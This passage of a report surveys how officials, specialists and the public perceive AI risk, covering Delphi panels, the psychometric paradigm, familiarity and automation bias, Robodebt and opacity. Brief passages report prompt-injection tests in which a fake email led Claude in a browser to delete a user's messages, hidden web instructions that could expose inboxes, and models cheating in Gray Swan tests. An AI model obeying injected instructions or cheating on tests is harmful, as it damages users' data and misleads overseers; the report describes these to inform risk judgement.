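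State legislators fall somewhere between them, though the evidence is thinner. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey for *How New Issues Become Polarized* and received 129 responses. The article came out in 2026, but the responses predate ChatGPT. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% of legislators agreed that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern, while the rest preferred the view that its benefits are tremendous and its risks not too hard to address. This result doesn't show which risks concerned them.

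Agreement that AI is risky can hide disagreement about particular risks. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. One opponent called bias a theoretical problem, and others doubted that anyone could carry out the check. The sponsors settled for transparency, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that only opened the software's records to the public. The legislators agreed that they disliked software whose workings were hidden, but not that it was likely to discriminate.

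The same survey suggests that officials and specialists might also produce similar lists because some officials take their rankings from specialists. Legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them, and on social and ethical questions both parties put academics and think tanks second on average.

Evidence from outside the US is scarce. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a two-round Delphi study in mid-2024 with 29 people who work on European AI policy. Of the 22 who answered a question about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. This looks more like the other Delphi panel's list than the American practitioners'. But only five of the 22 worked for the European Commission or Parliament, too few to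 show whether European officials differ from American ones. Most of the others were academics or worked for think tanks and non-profits. The wording of the question also encouraged answers about democracy, much as the American question encouraged answers about national security.

### Categories of risk and actual systems

All of these rankings concern types of harm, but an official usually has to decide about a specific system, for example whether a police force may use a face-recognition product or a benefits office may let a chatbot answer claimants. Two people who agree that misuse is the greatest danger can still disagree about which of those systems needs an inspection.

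The practitioners' answers changed when the question named a setting. Forty-two of them answered questions about AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which a government detects an attack and gives launch orders. Of these, 62% put faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations among the three greatest risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure, meaning the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. Automation bias is a form of overreliance, which the Delphi panel placed 20th of 24 by severity. The two results are compatible because the panel was averaging over every use of AI, and trusting a homework helper too much does less damage than trusting a missile warning too much. The panel also judged some settings to be more exposed than others, and rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance.

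Several practitioners could also imagine trusting an AI system with fixed, traceable rules in a nuclear crisis, but not a language model, because every answer would need checking and there would be no time to do it. Specialists could test this judgement about the systems. An earlier survey cited by Hatz and colleagues asked 690 local officials about uses of AI such as driverless cars and automated surgery, and approval varied widely across uses.

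Few studies ask officials and specialists to rate the same named systems, and none of these surveys does. Gray Swan's cheating tests ranked 20 models, but the surveys didn't ask officials which of those models they would worry about. Officials may agree with specialists that AI-enabled weapons and disinformation are serious risks and still not know which of the products they are considering is likely to fail.

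## How do people judge a risk they cannot measure?

An official deciding which of two chatbots to inspect seldom has a failure rate or an incident record for either. She must rely on risk perception, her intuitive judgement of how dangerous each one is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied such judgements by asking people to rate hazards and looking for the qualities that the frightening ones share. This approach, called the psychometric paradigm, began with hazards such as nuclear power, cars and X-rays, and researchers have since applied it to AI. Most participants were students, members of the public or specialists, so it is an inference that the results also apply to decision makers.

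### Thirty hazards and nine qualities

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues set the pattern for later studies. They gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans, using almost the same procedure (*What makes risk acceptable*, 2016).

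Some participants judged the benefits of each item, and others judged the risk of dying from it. The risk group had to include indirect deaths, such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations. They ranked the items, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be.

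In the last step, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm is immediate or delayed
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
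- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These ratings overlap. For example, people tend to think that the hazards they face voluntarily are also well understood and controllable. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying ones, and found that two were enough. The first, dread risk, combined mass death, likely death and gut-level fear. The second, unknown risk, combined novelty, delayed harm, involuntary exposure and poor understanding of the hazard. In later studies, dread also included lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits.

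The ratings from 2013 show how this works. Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but participants rated them very differently.

| Average rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 |
| People face it calmly (1) or dread it (7) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| A mishap is certain not to be fatal (1) or certain to be (7) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.68 |
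| Uncontrollable (1) or controllable (7) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 |
| Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 |

Slovic reported in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. The 2013 answers complicate this. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants, but in 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, but on average participants thought that level was about acceptable, while those who had rated risk wanted motor vehicles to be nearly eight times safer. So thinking something is dangerous is different from wanting someone to control it, at least in this small sample, which leaned towards the Democrats.

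### Why nuclear power came first

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how three lay groups and 15 specialists in risk assessment ranked 30 items by risk. The lay groups were League members, students and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people. The League members and students ranked nuclear power riskiest, the Active Club ranked it eighth and the specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists judged X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing much less risky.

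The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items and compared them with the ratings. Squaring the correlation between the two gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the death estimates account for.

| Group | Correlation of rated risk with estimated deaths | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.92 | 85% |
| League members | 0.62 | 38% |
| Active Club members | 0.56 | 31% |
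| Students | 0.50 | 25% |

The specialists treated risk as nearly the same as the number of deaths per year, and none of the nine qualities was related to their ratings. Lay people got the number of deaths wrong, and they also meant something else by risk.

People got the number wrong for smoking. The technical estimate was 150,000 deaths a year in the United States, but League members estimated 6,900 on average and students 2,400, according to *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a teaching resource that reprints the figures. A fact sheet would have helped anyone who believed the lower numbers.

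Nuclear power is different. League members and students gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year and still rated it the riskiest item, because they were thinking of an extraordinary year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out to be disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The government's Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, a figure that leaves out later cancers, and the odds against it at 2,000,000 to 1 for the coming year. Telling these people how few people nuclear power kills in a normal year would not have changed their minds, since they already thought the number was low. (Whether they were wrong to give disasters so much weight is a question for a later section.)

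### What averages hide

Dread and the other qualities appear to explain average lay judgements very well. In *Rating the Risks*, a combination of dread, lethality and estimated deaths in normal and disastrous years had a correlation of 0.95 with the average risk ratings that League members and students gave each hazard, and so accounted for about 90% of their variation. But averaging removes most of the disagreement between people.

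In an invented example, two people agree on how much they dread three hazards but disagree about how risky the hazards are:

| Hazard | Dread (both people) | Risk, first person | Risk, second person | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 70 | 40 | 55 |

The average risk rating rises by exactly 15 points for every two points of dread, so dread predicts the average perfectly. For each person, the correlation between dread and risk is only 0.5, so dread accounts for a quarter of the variation. The first person rates the middle hazard the safest, and the second rates it the most dangerous. Their disagreements cancel out in the average, so a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that dread explains all the variation in risk ratings.

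In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticized the psychometric paradigm, arguing that its usual factors explain only about a fifth of the variation when the analysis uses individual ratings instead of averages. Some of that drop is noise, because one person's answer on a seven-point scale is a crude measurement, but people also disagree. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how closely their participants agreed in ranking the risks, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and found a value of 0.37. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the rankings of two typical participants. The average ranking, however, had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ranking from 1978.

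The averages are therefore useful for predicting which technologies a country will argue about, and perhaps how a large legislature will lean, but they predict poorly what an individual procurement officer will think of a particular product.

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared specialists with the public by then, and found little evidence that specialists judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the specialists also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics known to affect risk perception. If most specialists are men, and women tend to rate risks higher than men do, the two groups' ratings will differ even if expertise has no effect. The best-known result also depends on 15 people who knew about risk assessment in general but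 were not necessarily specialists in the particular hazards they rated, such as handguns and food colouring.

### Liking a thing, and remembering its failures

The nine qualities describe the hazards that frighten people, but they do not explain how a person rates a hazard. Psychologists have proposed that people use heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one.

People often judge a risk they cannot measure by whether they like its source, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. People who like a technology tend to judge its risk low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it do the reverse. This pattern alone doesn't show that feelings affect the judgment, because useful things may simply be safer on average. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) reports an experiment in which people read short passages about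 technologies such as nuclear power. Some passages described only the benefits and others only the risks. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing about it. Similarly, a sales presentation about a product's benefits could make the product seem safer without mentioning safety.

People using the availability heuristic judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters were told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare. But they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought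 homicide was about as common as death from stroke, when stroke deaths were 11 times as common.

Newspapers had a similar slant. Two papers on opposite coasts ran more than three times as many articles about accidental deaths as about deaths from disease. People's estimates closely followed the number of deaths the papers reported, even after the researchers controlled for how common each cause was (correlations of 0.89 and 0.85). This doesn't prove that the coverage caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already worry about.

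People also tend to underestimate causes of failure that they are not shown. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, they put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". When researchers removed the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief for some students, the share for "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. An official who reads a supplier's list of possible AI failures may likewise take it to be nearly complete.

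### Do politicians judge like everyone else?

No study has put a representative group of decision makers through the 1978 procedure with AI products. The nearest experiments test whether people in office are less prone to common errors of judgement. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to people who were not politicians. The politicians did no better than the others, and did worse on some tasks. They were more inclined to keep spending on a failing course because they had already invested in it, and more attached to an option when the researchers presented it as the existing policy. The wording of a risky choice also strongly affected their decisions.

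These tasks did not test dread, affect or availability, but the results are evidence against the idea that elections select people who reason differently or that experience in office removes their biases. Attachment to existing policy could also lead decision makers to favour an AI system that an agency already uses over a safer replacement, although nobody has tested this.

Some decision makers may judge the facts about risks more accurately than the public. Viscusi (1999), in *How Do Judges Think about Risk?*, found that American judges made smaller errors about risks than the general public had in earlier studies, and education probably accounts for part of the difference. It is therefore reasonable to expect decision makers to know more of the facts than the public but make choices in similar ways. It is unclear whether they feel the same dread.

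### AI on the same scales

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied the paradigm to AI. They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, such as "AI independently drives automobiles", drawn at random from a list of 71. They judged how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

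| Average across scenarios | AI academics | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The academics saw less risk and more benefit than the public, but even they expected the scenarios to be slightly negative on balance. The differences between the groups were statistically significant but small compared with the differences between individuals. In their overall verdicts, the academics weighted benefit about three times as heavily as risk, while the public weighted it about twice as heavily.

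The results also fit the affect heuristic, at least for the public. The riskier people thought AI was, the less useful they tended to think it, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the academics. The academics more readily rated something as both useful and dangerous. They gave "AI can recreate itself" a risk of 60.0 and a benefit of 18.7, while the public gave it 51.8 and −12.7. Specialists may be better at judging risk and benefit separately, or may know more about each.

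On particular scenarios, the academics were not always the calmer group:

| Personal risk if, in ten years, AI... | AI academics | German public |
|---|---|---|
| independently drives automobiles | −11.1 | 36.1 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 15.7 | 49.0 |
| destroys humanity | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| destroys many jobs | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| divides society | 58.3 | 46.7 |
| knows everything about me | 74.4 | 60.8 |

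Only about 25 academics rated each scenario, so gaps of 10 or 15 points, such as the last two, could easily be chance. The gap on driverless cars is too large to be chance. The academics also rated the extinction of humanity as far less risky to themselves than a loss of privacy, which makes sense only if they took "risk" to include likelihood. They rated the likelihood of extinction at −76.0, while the public rated it at −19.8. The groups may therefore have agreed about how bad some outcomes would be and disagreed only about how likely they were.

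Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too. Among the 119 academics, 93 were men and the median age was 36.5, while just over half of the public sample were women and the median age was 51. The comparison did not adjust for either difference. The academics also answered in English and the public in German. Only 57 of the academics called themselves experts or better, and the other 62 described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed. Expertise probably explains some of the gap, but the study can't show how much.

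Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked about the chance of harm separately from its severity, which Brauner and colleagues did not. In October 2023, they surveyed 118 AI researchers and 396 registered US voters about 18 risks from advanced AI, from biased hiring to human extinction. The researchers had all published at one of the three leading machine learning conferences. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was to happen within a decade or two and rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

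Voters gave higher answers than the researchers on both questions, and the gap was larger for impact. The two groups still ranked the risks similarly. Both thought extinction and the collapse of civilisation were much less likely than economic disruption or the loss of privacy, but much worse. Voters gave extra weight to misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons, much as the US security practitioners did in 2026. Voters also thought catastrophes were more likely than the researchers did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down.

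Only about 1.5% of the 8,000 invited researchers took part, so the sample may over-represent those who were unusually worried or unusually calm. The survey is also three years old, and neither group had seen the agents of 2026. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether vivid possibilities had alarmed the voters or the researchers had reasons to play down risks that their own field creates. To make progress on such disagreements, they suggested that people examine what would cause an event when they disagree about its likelihood, and trace what would happen after it when they disagree about its impact.

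## Does familiarity make an AI system seem safer than it is?

Novelty helps make a hazard frightening, so we might expect people to fear an AI system less as they get to know it. People can know a system in three ways, which don't always go together. A procurement officer may have heard of a chatbot in the news, she may use it daily to draft letters, or she may understand how it works, how it fails and what it has access to. Any of these can make her feel that she knows the chatbot, but she learns little about how dangerous it is from hearing of it or using it.

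### Hearing of AI, using it and understanding it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured familiarity, experience and knowledge of AI separately in about 9,000 adults from nine countries. They asked whether people had heard about AI from friends, family or the news, and whether they had programmed or had used applications they recognised as AI. They tested knowledge with two quiz questions. Each person then decided whether aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After most answers, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, and the person could switch. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

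The table gives their estimates of how often people switched after advice from the AI.

| Kind of familiarity | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Having used or programmed it | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Understanding it (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate scores on each measure of familiarity relied on the AI most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. An official who has read some articles and tried a few tools may therefore rely on AI more than one who has done neither.

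The last column is the least reliable, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions fully right. The statistical model also fits a curve with a single bend, so its estimates for the best-informed respondents depend heavily on data from everyone else. But the unadjusted switching rates rise and fall too, so the bend is probably real. Respondents who switched were relying on the AI, which is not quite the same as thinking it safe, and relying on it was sensible whenever its advice was right.

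In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets scored almost twice as high on the quiz, and they followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds analysed, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. But they rejected correct advice about as often (44.4% against 45.1%).

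The cadets were more likely than the public both to say that AI has many beneficial uses and to worry about its dangers. Like the German AI academics, they seem to have judged benefit and risk more separately. Their knowledge of AI may not be what made them careful. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for several differences between the groups, a person's AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, but attending West Point did. Military training may have mattered more, or the cadets may have tried harder at a military task. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public.

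Hearing more about AI can also alarm people. Hatz and colleagues found that local officials grew more pessimistic about AI after ChatGPT's release, and the share who wanted the government to regulate it rose from 56% to 74%.

### Officials who use AI

The best evidence about decision makers concerns the second kind of familiarity, use. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 US local officials in October 2020. They scored each official from 0 to 3 for using AI at home or at work and for using film or music services that recommend titles. Each extra point was associated with 0.235 points more support for driverless cars on a five-point scale, and 0.165 points more for surgery by autonomous machines. An official who scored 3 would be about 0.7 points more favourable to driverless cars than one who scored 0, although using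 a film recommendation service doesn't teach people whether a driverless car will brake in time.

Officials who used AI more tended to support it for answering emergency calls, planning for natural disasters, ranking transplant patients, hiring local officials and watching military targets. There was no reliable link for prison sentences, general monitoring of the population or the use of military force. The article's abstract also lists facial recognition among the uses that AI users favoured, but the detailed results show no significant link.

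Supporting a system is different from thinking it safe or being willing to use it. These officials supported driverless cars more than autonomous surgery, yet worried more about the safety of the cars. Among them, 39% supported developing driverless cars more strongly than they were willing to ride in one, while the reverse was true of only 10%.

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, and found a similar pattern. In 2020, people who used AI were generally more supportive of autonomous cars, surgery and cyber defence. Scores on a short quiz about AI did not predict support for any of the uses of AI it asked about, though the researchers suspect that their quiz questions were too hard.

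The paper, subtitled "How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt", has stronger evidence for trust than for contempt. Among people who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42% supported driverless cars, compared with more than 60% of those who had used one, however often. Ride-hailing passengers already let someone else drive, so letting a machine drive is a smaller change for them.

According to one argument, people who do a job themselves are reluctant to let a machine take it over. But drivers were only slightly less favourable to driverless cars than people without a licence, and the difference could be due to chance, since only 123 people had no licence. The researchers also expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous cars, because patients always leave surgery to someone else, but they did not find it. If the argument is right, a manager who once processed benefit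 claims will be warier of claims software than of a program that screens job applicants, regardless of which is riskier, but nobody has tested this on managers.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so these surveys can't show that using AI makes anyone more favourable towards it. In an experiment that began in February 2023, researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random who would deal with an algorithm. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and surveyed them three times. About 1,500 completed the last survey.

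After the first survey, the workers could ask for a $3 task or a $1 task, and most had reason to want the better-paid one. Some then learned that an algorithm had assigned their task, and others that a member of staff had. Within each group, some got the task they wanted and others were told they were unsuitable for it. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked them whether algorithms should replace people in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols.

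Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to the workers' answers to questions about public policy, whether it had treated them well or badly. But the workers it assigned were less satisfied and put less effort into the job, and some complained that an algorithm could not know what they were capable of.

The comments the workers read did change their views. Their task was to rate experts' comments, and the researchers randomly varied whether the comments praised AI, criticised it or discussed fashion. Workers who read mostly praise were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read mostly criticism were 8 points less likely. The effects on support for using AI in decisions about parole and other punishments were small.

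This is evidence against the idea that contact with AI is enough to make people accept it. But the workers were only subject to a single AI decision about an eight-minute task. Many executives use AI heavily, and one who has used a chatbot every day for two years has had a much longer and more pleasant experience. The experiment also asked about support for AI in general, so workers' views of the particular algorithm that hired them may well have changed without the experiment detecting it.

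### Knowing less and wanting it more

In most of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. All 36 senior executives questioned for the paper at a European insurance company seemed to assume the opposite, since they said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

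Tully and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions instead of asking people how much they thought they knew. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test, and those with lower scores said they would let a chatbot do more of the writing on their assignments. Among 401 online workers in another study, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Among 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, those with ten fewer correct answers scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of preference for AI over a human, for tasks such as writing a recipe, planning a date and training new employees.

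In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. Follow-up surveys found that they did not think it more ethical either. The researchers think these people were drawn to AI because it seemed magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a funny story without having a sense of humour is more likely to feel awe, and awe makes people want to use AI. People who know about training data and pattern matching find the same story less astonishing.

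Two results support this explanation. The gap shrank for tasks that people regarded as objective, and in the last study it reversed for tasks that need no distinctly human qualities, with people who knew more preferring AI. However, the research on awe is about consumers. The researchers also measured knowledge without changing it, so some other difference between lower and higher scorers could explain the gap.

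A hospital manager who knows little about AI may be impressed by a chatbot that comforts patients but unmoved by a program that checks invoices, even if specialists have good evidence that the invoice program is safer. Tully, Longoni and Appel, in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, warn that such users may overestimate what AI can do or miss its limits. But an impressed manager may still be frightened, as people who scored lower on AI literacy were, so his enthusiasm doesn't show that he thinks the chatbot is safe.

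### Robodebt, a simple system that did great harm

A system can also be too ordinary to inspire awe or dread. Robodebt, as it is commonly known, was a program the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover suspected welfare overpayments. People wrote its rules by hand, so it was not AI in the sense used here. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission that investigated it called the automation "a system of business rules" and described it as extremely rigid. Such software tends to be more predictable than programs that learn from data, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) points out. Anyone who knew the rules could have worked out what Robodebt would do.

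People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, and the government paid them less in fortnights when they earned more. The tax office had figures from employers that covered longer periods, often a whole year. When the two did not match and nobody had explained the difference, Services Australia, the agency responsible, calculated some debts by averaging, which spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights.

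In an invented example with simplified rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

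| Per fortnight | First half of year (working) | Second half of year (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit after averaging | A$0 | A$300 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |

Averaging takes A$200, half of the A$400 above the limit, off each of her 13 payments. The government then demands A$2,600 from her, although she owes nothing. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

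Income averaging works if people earn the same amount every fortnight, but very few welfare recipients do. Only about 5% of people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had stable incomes over a financial year, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with variable incomes, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. These figures came from the social services department's data, so the government had the data to test the method before using it.

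The scheme looked like routine automation because comparing benefit claims with tax records was an established way to look for overpayments, the arithmetic was simple, and the government introduced it as a savings measure in a budget. To people who would never receive one of its letters, it had almost none of the qualities that make a hazard frightening. The minister who took the proposal to Cabinet testified that he had been told averaging was an established practice. The Commissioner rejected that evidence as untrue, but the testimony shows how naturally familiarity can be used as a defence.

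Familiarity does not explain everything about Robodebt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the pilot began, that averaging did not fit the law. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the Commission listed suppressed concerns and the lack of any review before debts went out among the scheme's failings. The Commission also concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. A clerk who saw the woman's file might have noticed that she had lost her job in December.

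The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its 2023 final report that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and wrote that it had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Two years earlier, a Federal Court judge had found that the government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

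A computer scientist who studied only the Robodebt program would have found that it worked as designed. Judging the scheme's risk also required knowing how much poor people's earnings vary, how many letters would go out and how a false debt would affect someone with no savings.

### New powers under an old name

Robodebt went through several names, including Online Compliance Intervention and Check and Update Past Income, while still basing some debts on income averaging. AI products, by contrast, often keep the same name and chat window while the system behind them changes.

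Even if a product never changes, using it without trouble is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose an official has used a chatbot 300 times without seeing it make a harmful mistake. If it made one in 1% of uses, the chance of 300 clean uses would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Her experience therefore makes a rate much above 1% unlikely, but it can't rule out lower rates, which would still lead to many harmful mistakes in a widely used product. This reasoning also depends on her having noticed every mistake and on other people using the chatbot as she does.

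Even that much evidence may no longer apply when the product changes. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, where previously it had relied mainly on a list of saved details. In July 2025, it added an agent mode, which users could choose from a menu in the same chat window. The agent could operate its own computer, visit websites, fill in forms and run code, and users could connect it to their email. Someone who had learned over two years that ChatGPT sometimes invents references knew something true and useful, but could not tell from this whether a web page with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT reveal what was in their inbox.

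When Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that worked inside the Chrome browser in August 2025, its testers' prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test without the safeguards, a fake security email led Claude to delete a user's messages, which a chatbot with no access to a mailbox can't do.

Wider use can also make a system riskier, even if it gains no new features. Before 2026, a 20-person American army unit used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to match a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues recount that US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. An officer who knew Maven from the earlier work would know the software well but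 have less basis for judging how often commanders check its output when they have thousands of targets to consider.

Nobody has measured how far users carry their old impressions over to a changed product. The worker experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since participants did not generalise from one algorithm to others. But those workers had no shared name or screen to encourage them to generalise, whereas a person who opens the same chat window every morning has both. Updates can also reach an organisation without a new purchase to prompt a review, and free tools may never have been reviewed. The official's 300 trouble-free uses are evidence about the version she used, so she needs to ask what the current one can read, what it remembers and what it can do without her permission.

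## Does opacity make an AI system seem more dangerous than it is?

Sometimes it does. An official who asks a supplier what her chatbot can read and do may get no answer, or one she can't follow, and experiments show that people are warier of a decision process they feel they don't understand. But feeling that they understand a system is a poor guide to its safety, because people who see more of it, or read an explanation of it, can also end up trusting it more than it deserves. Most of these experiments involved members of the public, so decision makers may not react the same way.

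### Three kinds of opacity

*How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system's workings secret. The people who deal with the system may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may have learned its behaviour from data on such a large scale that even its makers can't trace how it reached a particular output. One product can be opaque in all three ways, but each has different consequences for risk.

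A supplier's secrecy can be evidence that its system is unsafe, even though it doesn't change how often the system fails, because suppliers with bad test results have more reason to hide them. In an invented example, 20 of 100 products are unsafe. Suppliers of unsafe products withhold their test results 80% of the time, and suppliers of safe ones do so 40% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets. That leaves 16 unsafe products and 32 safe ones without results, so a product without results has a one-in-three chance of being unsafe instead of one in five. A buyer has reason to worry more, although most products without results are safe. If both groups withheld results equally often, the chance would stay at one in five.

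A system can seem opaque to a procurement officer because she lacks technical skill, even though an engineer she could hire may understand it easily. Her confusion doesn't make the system fail more often, but it can make the system riskier to use, for example if she gives an agent access to files it doesn't need. Systems that are easy to understand can also be unsafe. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, ran on a few handwritten rules.

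The third kind of opacity applies to practically every large trained network, so it can't help a buyer choose between them. All the models in Gray Swan's cheating tests are opaque in this sense, yet some cheated far more often than others. This opacity does mean that nobody can rule out a rare failure by inspecting the network, so confidence has to come from testing and monitoring. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence of what it did.

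People can sometimes predict what a system will do even when nobody can fully explain it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, 2026), 1,250 people predicted the behaviour of 25 algorithms that rank posts in a social media feed. Popowski argues that people can predict even a complex algorithm if it tracks a concept they already have, the concept is a single idea, and the algorithm applies it much as they would. For example, a filter that hides rude posts might depend on millions of numbers, but a user who knows what rudeness is could guess most of what it will hide.

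### Why a doctor seems easier to understand

How opaque an algorithm seems depends partly on what people compare it with. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants, who overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. They therefore believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm.

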